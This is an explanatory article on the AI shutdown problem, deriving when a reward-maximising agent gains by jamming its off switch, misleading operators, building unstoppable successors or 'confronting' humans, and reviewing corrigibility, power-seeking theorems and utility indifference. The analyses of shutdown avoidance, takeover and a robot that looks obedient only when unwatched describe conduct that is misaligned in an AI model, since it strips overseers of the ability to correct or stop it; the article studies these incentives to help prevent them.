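# Reward functions that give an agent no reason to seek power or avoid shutdown: the formal conditions and their limits

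## When avoiding shutdown pays: the basic inequality

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, designers express a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns numerical rewards. The system, or agent, receives a reward after each action and learns or computes a way of behaving that collects as much reward as possible over time. The rewards stop when someone switches the agent off, so shutdown is a loss under most reward functions. An agent that can disable its off switch, or persuade its operators not to use it, may collect more reward by doing so. Researchers call the task of designing a capable agent without this incentive the shutdown problem.

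Avoiding shutdown is one form of power-seeking, which means gathering resources, influence or freedom of action because they help with almost any goal. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, treat shutdown avoidance as the crucial form. Under nearly every definition of power, an agent that cannot act has none, so a power-seeking agent will avoid shutdown. An agent that seeks power in other ways but lets people switch it off can probably do only limited damage, because people will switch it off once they notice, though this assumes they notice in time.

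### The model

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

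The discount factor multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps off still counts for about a third. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it counts for about a thousandth, and an agent with $\gamma = 0$ is myopic: only the current step matters to it. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same sum when the first action is $a$:

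$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest $Q$.

Shutdown is modelled as a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it can no longer act. Gunter and colleagues let the modeller decide which states count. The modeller could include only shutdowns within five minutes of deployment, or only those where the agent has not first created remote subagents. The second condition is harder to specify than it looks, but some version of it is necessary, because an agent with a working copy on another server has not shut down in any sense its operators care about.

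### The price of a jammed button

Take a robot that sorts parcels. It earns $r$ per step while it runs and 0 after shutdown. Its operator will press a stop button at the next step with probability $p$; if she does not, the threat is over and the robot runs on for good. Right now the robot can carry on sorting and leave the button alone, or it can pay a one-off cost $c$, in units of reward, to jam the button while it sorts. Write $V_{\text{on}}$ for the value of running on and $V_{\text{off}}$ for the value of being shut down. Then

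$$Q(\text{comply}) = r + \gamma\left[(1-p)V_{\text{on}} + p V_{\text{off}}\right], \qquad Q(\text{block}) = r - c + \gamma V_{\text{on}}.$$

Subtract one from the other, and blocking pays exactly when

$$c < \gamma\, p\, (V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}).$$

The right-hand side is the gain from blocking. It equals the value the robot loses by going from on to off, multiplied by the probability $p$ of a press and discounted by one step because the press comes one step later. If jamming only lowers the probability of a press, the size of that drop replaces $p$.

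A reward of $r$ at every step forever has a discounted total of $r/(1-\gamma)$. Set $r = 1$, $p = 0.5$ and $V_{\text{off}} = 0$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of continuing to run is 10, and the gain from blocking shutdown is $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 4.5$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the value of continuing to run is 2, and the gain is 0.5. If jamming the button reduces the robot's reward by 1, the robot jams it when $\gamma = 0.9$ but keeps sorting when $\gamma = 0.5$, even though the operator and the reward per parcel are the same.

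Somewhere between those two discount factors lies the point where blocking starts to pay. Put $V_{\text{on}} = r/(1-\gamma)$ into the inequality, multiply both sides by $1-\gamma$ and collect the terms in $\gamma$:

$$c(1-\gamma) < \gamma p r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{c}{c + p r}.$$

With $c = 1$ the threshold is $1/1.5$, or 2/3. It falls towards 0 as $c$ does, so when blocking loses no reward, an agent blocks if it gives any weight to the future.

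Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out a close relative of this threshold for a more dramatic choice: whether a self-interested AI would seize control from humans or leave them able to turn it off. The main difference lies in the threat. Humans there shut the agent down with probability $p$ at every step, not just the next one, until the agent "confronts" them, which always works and ends the threat for good. Confronting costs $C$ and also uses up that step's reward. Staying cooperative is then worth $r/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, and confronting at once is worth $-C + \gamma r/(1-\gamma)$. At $C = 0$ the two are equal when $(1-p)\gamma^2 - 2\gamma + 1 = 0$, whose only root below 1 is

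$$\gamma^* = \frac{1-\sqrt{p}}{1-p} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{p}}.$$

Since the confronting agent gives up one step's reward, $C = 0$ matches $c = r$ for the robot, whose threshold is then $1/(1+p)$. At $p = 0.5$ that makes 0.586 for the recurring threat against 0.667 for the single one. The gap matters more when shutdown is unlikely. A 1% chance that comes once is worth a step's reward only to an agent with $\gamma$ above 0.990; a 1% chance at every step is worth it above 0.909. The highest cost worth paying, with $r = 1$ and any forgone reward counted in the cost, shows the same thing:

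| $\gamma$ | $p$ | Threat at the next step only | Threat at every step (Saklakov's model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 49.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 4.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.50 | 8.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

So a patient agent under light but permanent oversight has a much stronger reason to remove it than the one-step example suggests. However, both models overstate the case for blocking shutdown, because they assume that the attempt always succeeds and that an agent that succeeds loses nothing beyond what it gives up at the start. Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted agent will confront by default unless it is aligned, and represents an aligned agent by a $C$ so large that confronting is never worthwhile. This describes the goal without specifying which reward function would produce such a $C$.

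### When the agent has to guess

In an MDP the robot knows the state exactly. In a partially observed MDP (POMDP) it sees only signals about the state, so it acts on a belief, which is a set of probabilities, one for each state, that it updates as signals arrive. In the inequality, $p$ becomes the probability the robot currently assigns to a press coming.

Suppose the robot starts with a 10% belief that the operator intends to press the button. She frowns 90% of the time when she intends to press it and 10% of the time when she doesn't. At $\gamma = 0.9$, before any frown, the expected gain from blocking is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.9$. This is less than the 1 unit of reward it loses by blocking, so the robot leaves the button alone. After a frown, its belief rises to $0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5$ and the expected gain to 4.5, so it blocks the button. If the operator had only watched the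 robot when she wasn't frowning, it would have looked perfectly obedient.

Gunter and colleagues argue that the plain MDP probably suffices even for such cases, because an MDP can nearly reproduce the dynamics of any POMDP. The usual construction treats each belief as a state, which creates infinitely many states, so a theorem about finite MDPs does not automatically apply. Gunter and colleagues treat learning agents similarly. If the agent's memory counts as part of the state, a policy that changes with experience becomes a fixed policy on a larger set of states.

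### Adding a constant to every reward

In an MDP that never ends, adding the same constant $k$ to every reward raises each state's value by $k/(1-\gamma)$ and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the agent can be shut down, the ranking can change, because the agent receives $k$ only while it is running. The value of staying on becomes $(r+k)/(1-\gamma)$, the value of being off remains 0, and the gain from blocking shutdown becomes $\gamma p (r+k)/(1-\gamma)$.

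For the patient robot at even odds, $k = 1$ doubles the gain to 9. With $k = -1$ the gain is 0, and the robot is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. With $k = -2$ it earns $-1$ per step, running on is worth $-10$, and the robot would give up as much as 4.5 in reward to turn a possible press into a certain one. It is now shutdown-seeking, meaning that it has an incentive to bring about its own shutdown. Ordinary design choices can produce such a robot, since designers often give an agent a small penalty per step so that it finishes quickly.

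*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for AIXI, an idealised learning agent that no computer could run, and for related agents. The paper defines death as the point where the environment stops sending the agent any input, and shows that for an agent maximising value this is equivalent to entering a death state where the reward is always 0. If the agent knows its environment and all rewards are zero or more, it avoids certain death, provided some action has a value other than 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between $-1$ and 0 is enough to make an agent that avoids death seek it.

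The constant can also come from training. Some systems learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a case where the learned function measures how good each action is compared with the best one available, and developers then use it as though it were a reward. Adding a constant to this function doesn't change how well it fits the data, but when tasks differ in length, the constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable. One remedy is to extend each task with endless steps at reward 0 after its end state and include those steps in the learning. Across 30 test MDPs, this brought the function's highest value in each state closer to 0.

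If a designer doesn't choose a reward for the shutdown state, it is usually 0 by default. Whether 0 is high or low depends on all the other rewards.

### What the designer wants instead

Making the robot seek shutdown is no solution, since a robot that rushes to its off switch sorts no parcels. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, drew up the list of aims that later work mostly starts from. In their model a shutdown button may or may not go down, and a satisfactory utility function (their term for what the agent maximises) should meet at least five demands:

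1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause the press in some other way.
4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its task.

"Corrigibility" broadly defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists outside correction, which includes repairing a broken off switch or at least reporting it. In the narrower sense that suits the formal results, a corrigible agent accepts shutdown and correction without trying to prevent, cause or manipulate them. The paper reports no known design that meets all five of its demands.

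Their first theorem is an early form of the blocking inequality. An agent gains by taking an action that loses $\chi$ in value and lowers the probability of a press by $\delta$ when $\delta$ times the value gap between the unpressed and pressed cases exceeds $\chi$ times the original probability that the button stays unpressed. Unlike the blocking inequality, the theorem has no discount factor, because the model has only three time steps, and the agent loses $\chi$ only if it is still running on its task afterwards. The other terms match one to one. The second theorem shows that if the pressed case is worth too much, the agent gains by causing the press. In the worst version, an agent that cannot reach its own button deliberately does something harmful so that its programmers will press it.

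Soares and colleagues reject the obvious fix of raising $c$ by penalising deception, tampering and the rest. A penalty covers only the methods the designer thought to describe, so the agent still gains from finding one it doesn't cover. $c$ is the smallest loss the agent would incur from any method it can find, which the designer does not control. They would rather remove the incentive than outweigh it with penalties, and they argue that code which searches for ways to harm its programmers is a mistake even when everyone expects the search to fail.

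The requirement that the agent otherwise pursue its task rules out trivial solutions. A robot with $r = 0$ or $\gamma = 0$ never gives up anything to block shutdown, but a robot with $r = 0$ also has no reason to sort. The requirement is also in tension with the one about successors, because checking that every new piece of software obeys the button takes time that the agent could have used for the task. Soares and colleagues could not say how much time an agent should spend on these checks.

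Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, starts from a shorter version of the list by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which requires an agent to shut down when the button is pressed, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. That is a fair point about catastrophes, but it is less convincing for ordinary work, where an agent that can get itself switched off whenever the task goes badly is unreliable.

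Thorstad also objects that formal results on shutdown usually ignore the evidence a shutdown request gives the agent, and this objection applies to the robot. Suppose the agent's reward takes account of human welfare, and an urgent plea to stop leads it to assign a 10% probability to an outcome worth $-100$. Then $V_{\text{on}}$ falls from 10 to $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, and the agent no longer gains by blocking shutdown, even if blocking itself takes away no reward. A plea has this effect only if the agent's reward depends on what the human is worried about. The sorting robot learns nothing about parcels from a plea, but the plea raises $p$, which increases the gain from blocking.

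### The compliance condition and its margin

The blocking inequality generalises to any agent that maximises expected reward. Let $b$ range over all the ways of avoiding shutdown that are open to the agent in state $s$: jamming the button, misleading the operator, building a successor without a button. The compliance condition is

$$Q(s, \text{comply}) \;\ge\; \max_b\, Q(s, b),$$

which means that accepting shutdown is worth at least as much to the agent as avoiding it. The margin is the left side minus the right. For the robot it is $c - \gamma p (V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}})$. With $c = 1$ and even odds it stands at $-3.5$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and at $+0.5$ for $\gamma = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 2/3$ it is exactly 0, complying and blocking are both optimal, and nothing in the reward function settles which the robot does.

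The margin depends on a maximum over $b$, so it can shrink even when the reward function stays the same. If an agent becomes more capable and finds easier ways to avoid shutdown, $c$ drops, and a condition that used to hold can fail.

The condition guards against only one of the two failures in the 2015 list. A robot with a reward of $-1$ per step satisfies it easily, and spends its effort on getting switched off. To rule that out as well, let $d$ be the cost of making a press certain. Causing the press pays when $d < \gamma(1-p)(V_{\text{off}} - V_{\text{on}})$, so neither kind of interference pays as long as

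$$-\frac{d}{\gamma(1-p)} \;\le\; V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}} \;\le\; \frac{c}{\gamma p}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and even odds, the two values may differ by up to 2.22 in either direction if both costs are 1, and by up to 0.22 if both are 0.1. Soares and colleagues also note in a footnote that the values of the pressed and unpressed cases have to match more closely as the cost of manipulation falls. Adding a compensating reward for shutdown is an attempt to make them match exactly.

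The safety a margin provides depends on where the margin comes from. The impatient robot has a margin of 0.5 when blocking costs 1, and it would still comply if the true reward per step were nearly twice what its designer assumed. With a blocking cost of 5, the patient robot also has a margin of 0.5, but an error of a little over 11% in the reward would eliminate it, because the error recurs at every future step and the patient robot gives those steps more weight. Saklakov makes a rough allowance for such errors in the opposite case, where confronting pays, and treats the incentive as significant only if confronting gains at least 5% over cooperating. Saklakov admits that the figure is arbitrary, but reasons that someone who can estimate payoffs only to within a per cent or so should not read much into a gap below 5%.

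A proposed reward function therefore raises three questions: whether the compliance condition holds, how large the margin is compared with the likely errors in the reward and in the model of the environment, and whether anybody can check either of these. For the robot, we can answer all three with one subtraction, because $r$, $p$, $c$, $\gamma$ and $V_{\text{off}}$ are given. For a trained neural network, nobody has written down an $r$ or a $\gamma$ that we could read off, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it could avoid shutdown.

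## Which reward functions make accepting shutdown optimal, and how rare they are

The compliance condition compares values in one state. To make a whole policy optimal, a designer needs a similar condition to hold in every state, and a finite MDP has finitely many of these conditions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, so that they could infer a reward from observed behaviour. A designer can use the same result by choosing the policy first and then solving for the rewards.

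### The list of inequalities

Suppose the reward depends only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and every action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s'),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of following $\pi$. So the next state under $\pi$ must be worth, on average, at least as much as the next state under any other action. The current reward $R(s)$ does not appear, because the agent receives it whichever action it takes, as Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out. The values are weighted sums of the rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards.

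Take a robot with three states. In *asked*, the operator has asked it to stop. It can comply, which takes it to *off*; ignore her, which leaves it in *asked*; or jam the button, which takes it to *jammed*. In *jammed* it can run on, or it can repair the button and return to *asked*. In *off* it can do nothing. Write $a$, $j$ and $o$ for the reward per step in *asked*, *jammed* and *off*. The designer wants the robot to comply when asked and to repair a jammed button. Under that policy *off* is worth $o/(1-\gamma)$, *asked* is worth $a$ plus $\gamma$ times that, and *jammed* is worth $j$ plus $\gamma$ times the value of *asked*. The comparisons simplify to

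$$\begin{aligned}
\text{comply rather than ignore:}\quad & o \ge a\\
\text{comply rather than jam:}\quad & (1+\gamma)\,o \ge j + \gamma a\\
\text{repair rather than run on:}\quad & (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\, o \ge j
\end{aligned}$$

The middle line follows from the other two. If the reward for being off is the default 0, the rewards for ignoring the operator and for continuing to run with a jammed button must both be 0 or less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, if the reward for ignoring her is $-1$ per step, the reward for running with a jammed button must be at most $-0.1$ per step.

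Any reward that is the same in all three states, such as the all-zero reward, satisfies every inequality. But it also makes every policy optimal, including jamming, so the inequalities are useful only when they are strict. With $o = 0$, $a = -1$ and $j = -2$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, the left sides exceed the right sides by 1, 2.9 and 1.9, and the designer's policy is the only optimal one.

### What a single reward can express

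All this assumes a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and perhaps the action, but not on the history. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that every policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward. One such reward gives 0 for the policy's chosen action and $-1$ for every other action. But writing down that reward requires already knowing what the policy does in every state, so reinforcement learning would not be needed to find the policy.

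Skalse and Abate treat a task as a ranking of all policies, from best to worst. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the policies that training does reach. Even if the optimal policy under a reward accepts shutdown, the reward can still rank a robot that sorts well and jams the shutdown button above one that sorts badly and complies.

Under this stricter standard a lot turns out to be inexpressible. If one reward reproduces the ranking that some rule derives from several separate objectives, Skalse and Abate prove, then a weighted sum of those objectives reproduces it too. A weighted sum always has an exchange rate. So no single Markov reward can rank policies by obedience first and parcels second, with no number of parcels making up for any disobedience, except in degenerate cases such as two objectives that rank all policies alike.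 (In one given finite environment, a large enough weight on obedience does pick out the same *best* policy. It gets the rest of the ranking wrong.)

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some looser tasks, including ones where the designer only names a set of acceptable policies, have no Markov reward either. One of their examples can be restated with off switches. A robot walks back and forth between two off switches, and at each it can leave the switch alone or jam it. The designer wants at least one switch to keep working, so three of the four policies are acceptable: jam neither, jam only the first, or jam only the second. If all three are optimal, then jamming is optimal at each switch, so jamming both is optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore make exactly the three acceptable policies optimal.

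The designer can require only that the acceptable policies be better than the bad one, which a penalty for each jam achieves. Alternatively, the state can record whether the other switch still works, so that the reward can penalize having both jammed. The same problem arose when Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward worked for some of the sets.

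An ordinary reward function can express "comply when asked", since that names an action in a state. "Stay able to be shut down" is different because it concerns what could happen, whether or not it does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and give the very similar example "you should always be able to return to the start state". They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the modal task does, but that no ordinary reward does so in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment's transition probabilities.

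An example with two buildings shows why. Each has a cellar full of parcels and an off switch upstairs. In one building the cellar door opens from the inside, and in the other it locks permanently behind the robot. A robot that goes down and stays there passes through the same states and takes the same actions in both buildings, so any ordinary reward function gives it the same total in both. The same is true of a robot that stays upstairs. But the task requires the designer to prefer the cellar trip in one building and rule it out in the other.

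A designer who knows the building can mark the cellar as forbidden by hand. Skalse and Abate object that this requires listing every state from which the agent can return, which defeats the purpose of a method meant for unknown environments. Algorithms exist for some modal tasks, mostly in work on penalising side effects and gains in power, but they compute the reward from a model of which states the agent can reach instead of fixing it in advance.

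### How large the set is

So rewards that make shutdown optimal exist in any environment the designer knows. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used a counting argument to address how likely a reward is to be one of them when nobody has aimed for it. A small graph is enough to illustrate the argument.

At a fork, the agent can enter either a corridor or the off state, which leads only back to itself. From the corridor it can enter any of $n$ rooms, each of which also leads only back to itself. Each state has its own reward.

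Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R$ is the value an optimal agent would obtain from $s$ if its reward function were $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the discounted total into something like an average per step, so the result stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

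Suppose each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the off state the agent gets the same draw forever, so its power is 1/2. From the corridor it picks the best of $n$ draws, which averages $n/(n+1)$, or 0.75 with three rooms. Going down the corridor is power-seeking in this sense, because it leads to a state from which the agent could do well under more goals.

But this depends on the distribution over reward functions. If they all gave reward only for being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by rearranging rewards. In the undiscounted case, the agent maximises average reward per step.

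1. Start from any reward function under which *off* pays strictly more than every room. The agent goes to *off* and stays.
2. Swap the rewards of *off* and room 1 and leave the rest alone. Room 1 now pays most, and the agent heads down the corridor.
3. The same swap undoes itself, so two different rewards that favour *off* never turn into the same reward that favours room 1.
4. Among all the rearrangements of the original reward, then, at least as many favour staying on as favour *off*.

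Since this works for any starting reward, at least half of the rearrangements make avoiding *off* optimal. Turner and colleagues left open whether more rooms would strengthen the result.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that they do. Their proof gets a stronger bound by using all the rooms. It swaps *off* with room 1, then goes back and swaps it with room 2 instead, and so on. The top reward lands in a different room each time, so each reward function that favours *off* produces $n$ distinct ones that favour staying on. The share that favours staying on is therefore at least $n/(n+1)$. The example in both papers has three such loops besides shutdown, so the bound rises from "at least half" to "at least three-quarters". The words "at least" cover ties, which count as agreeing. In a game of Pac-Man with three possible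 endings worth 10, 5 and 0, the values can be assigned in six ways, and immediate death is best in two of them.

With independent, identically distributed continuous rewards, ties have probability zero and each of the $n+1$ loops is equally likely to give the most reward. Shutdown is therefore optimal with probability $1/(n+1)$.

Discounting softens this. An agent that takes the corridor spends one step there before it reaches a room, so *off* wins when its reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)$ times the corridor's reward plus $\gamma$ times the best room's. For uniform rewards the probability is

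$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{n+1}.$$

| Rooms | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 50% | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| 99 | 50% | 25.5% | 5.9% | 1% |

A myopic agent considers only the next state's reward, so shutting down and staying on are equally likely to be optimal, however many rooms it could reach later. The more weight an agent gives to future rewards, the more those rooms affect which choice is optimal.

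Even when a reward function makes shutdown optimal, a small error in it can change that. When the reward for *off* exceeds all $n$ uniform draws for the rooms, it beats the best room by $1/(n+2)$ on average, which is 0.2 with three rooms and about 0.01 with ninety-nine. A larger environment therefore makes a suitable reward function less likely and reduces the error it can tolerate.

Even these figures flatter the designer, since a reward that makes *off* the best place of all produces a shutdown-seeking robot. Suppose the operator either leaves the robot alone for good or asks it to stop, and the robot knows which. Left alone, it can choose *off* or one of $m$ ordinary jobs. Once asked, it can choose *off* or one of $n$ ways of carrying on regardless. A suitable reward puts *off* above all $n$ ways of refusing but below at least one ordinary job. For undiscounted random rewards the probability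 is

$$\frac{1}{n+1} - \frac{1}{m+n+1},$$

which for $m = n = 3$ is about 11%, against 25% for *off* beating the refusals alone. And this leaves out any chance the robot has to influence whether the request comes.

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies in finite MDPs. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and showed that the same proportions hold for agents that choose better outcomes only with higher probability, for agents that accept anything above a threshold, and even for agents that minimise their reward. An agent that prefers the worst outcome also mostly stays on, because most of the outcomes follow from staying on. The theorems count outcomes, so their force depends on whether the count resembles the way real agents get their goals.

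### From a count to a catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that it does not, or at least that nobody has shown that it does. He objects to using these theorems to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Such arguments rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

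Thorstad separates three versions of the instrumental convergence thesis. The weakest is that power would help with many goals, which hardly anyone disputes. A stronger version is that many agents would pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Arguments that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe need the strongest version, and Thorstad raises three objections to deriving it from the theorems.

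One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs agents that want to disempower people. An agent can keep its options open for other reasons, such as saving whales. Turner and colleagues do suggest that agents with $\gamma$ near 1 will accumulate resources at others' expense, but they label this a conjecture. Thorstad is right about this, though the objection barely weakens the narrower claim about shutdown that the theorems address.

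Thorstad's second objection replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep, say. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most rewards favour going there. In the graph above, with three rooms and 97 separate dreams in place of *off*, an undiscounted agent with random rewards ends up in a dream with 97% probability. Anyone who accepts this result has an easy fix for the shutdown problem. Replying that a sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally means abandoning the counting argument, because the same could be true of the rooms.

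The third objection is that an agent acts on its own values, regardless of what agents with rearranged values would do. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at $-100$. Someone with these two values swapped would rob her, but that does not mean Thorstad nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more bad rearrangements without making him more dangerous. Similarly, an agent that learned from reasonable data to prefer shutdown over harming people would not have that preference by luck.

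Turner and colleagues already concede part of this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that some rearrangements are likelier than others in practice. They add only that a reward without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

A better reply concedes that the rearrangements don't model how anyone chooses a reward. Designers write rewards for tasks. A reward for parcels is positive in many running states and zero in the off state, so *off* is worse than every room with a parcel in it, and showing this doesn't require probability. Thorstad is right that real rewards differ from random ones, but ordinary task rewards favor avoiding shutdown more than random ones do.

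The same observation helps with Dreamland. Rewards usually depend on a few features of a state, so it makes sense to count only the differences that can affect the reward. Turner and Tadepalli do this for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a reward that assigns a value to each of four items. A player who stays in the first room can end up holding a key or nothing, while one who leaves can end up with a sword, a torch or an amulet. Across all rearrangements of the four values, leaving the room is best at least three times as often as staying. Splitting a room into a thousand near-identical screens would not change that figure, and splitting *off* into 97 dreams would likewise make no difference if none of the dreams contained a parcel.

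This reply does not cover agents whose goals come from something other than a task reward. Thorstad's confidence is based largely on language models, which pick up a good deal of moral understanding from text. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. One model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a trained agent would do. Turner and Tadepalli's argument about training is partly speculative. They expect that developers can direct better learning algorithms toward more kinds of outcome, so the counting argument applies more fully to those algorithms. They give the example of DQN, an early game-playing system that never gets the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* and so stays in the first room whatever the reward for items. Krakovna and Kramár have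 since extended the theorems to goals that agents learn in training.

A modest version of the shutdown result holds despite Thorstad's objections. If the reward function is chosen without giving the off state special treatment, accepting shutdown will rarely be optimal. The argument for catastrophe needs premises about what agents value and how they learn, which the theorems do not include.

### Solving for the reward

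A designer who knows the environment completely can use an algorithm from Abel and colleagues to find a suitable reward function, if one exists. The algorithm starts from the set of acceptable policies. It computes how often, with discounting, each of them visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A linear program then searches for a reward function that gives all the acceptable policies the same value and each of these neighbouring policies a value at least $\epsilon$ lower, with $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\epsilon$ is above 0, the algorithm returns the reward function; otherwise, it reports that none exists. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

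Here $\epsilon$ is a margin measured from the starting state. It is meaningful only relative to the range of the rewards, because doubling every reward also doubles $\epsilon$.

The method also works for several candidate environments at once, provided they share the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them, as in the two-buildings problem. They conclude that the designer has to know exactly which environment the agent will inhabit, or risk finding that no single reward will work.

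## Paying the agent for being shut down

Solving for a whole reward function requires a complete model of the environment. A designer who already has a reward for the task can instead try changing only one number, the value of being off.

The reward for death affects the agent's behavior even if nobody chooses it. At the default of 0, the AIXI agents that Martin and colleagues studied avoid death when their other rewards are positive and seek it when those rewards are negative. To set the value of death directly, the designer has to add an explicit off state to the agent's model and give it a reward.

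*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of how the reward assigned to shutdown changes an agent's choice. At each step, the agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has a weight of 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. If the agent receives nothing after the end, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so it chooses action 1. If it instead receives $x$ per step forever once everything ends, always choosing action 2 is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(1+x)$. The agent therefore avoids the risk when $x < 0.5$, takes it at every step when $x > 0.5$, and is indifferent when $x = 0.5$.

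Wyeth and Hutter themselves doubt that AIXI has a built-in attitude to death. Its probabilities for the next input can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to interpret it as ignorance, since some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions. Even if the shortfall does represent the chance of dying, AIXI judges danger poorly because it never observes its own death. Each risk it survives counts as evidence that the environment is safe, so its estimated chance of dying on the path it takes tends to 0. An explicit off state with its own reward at least makes clear which event the designer is rewarding.

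### Utility indifference

The natural payment is exactly what the agent expected to get by continuing. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI that planned to defect would seize the detonator first. Armstrong instead ties the explosives to a random event and edits the AI's utility function $u$ so that both outcomes of the event are equally good. In each world $\omega$ where the event sets off the explosives, the new utility is

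$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

Among worlds with the same history up to the event, $U(E_1)$ is the average utility of those in which the explosives go off, and $U(E_0)$ is the average utility of those in which they don't. Subtracting $U(E_1)$ and adding $U(E_0)$ replaces the utility the AI expected from being destroyed with the utility it expected from surviving. All other worlds keep their old utility.

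The main attraction of the method is that the designer doesn't have to understand $u$, only to be able to read and edit it. The payment is calculated from whatever utility function the AI has, so the AI stays indifferent to shutdown even if $u$ is badly chosen.

Armstrong wanted the event to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI can't change. Soares and colleagues put a shutdown button in its place, which an agent can influence. Let $U_N$ be the utility for the normal task, $U_S$ a utility that rewards shutting down, and $a$ the agent's first action. Their corrected utility is

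$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does,}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

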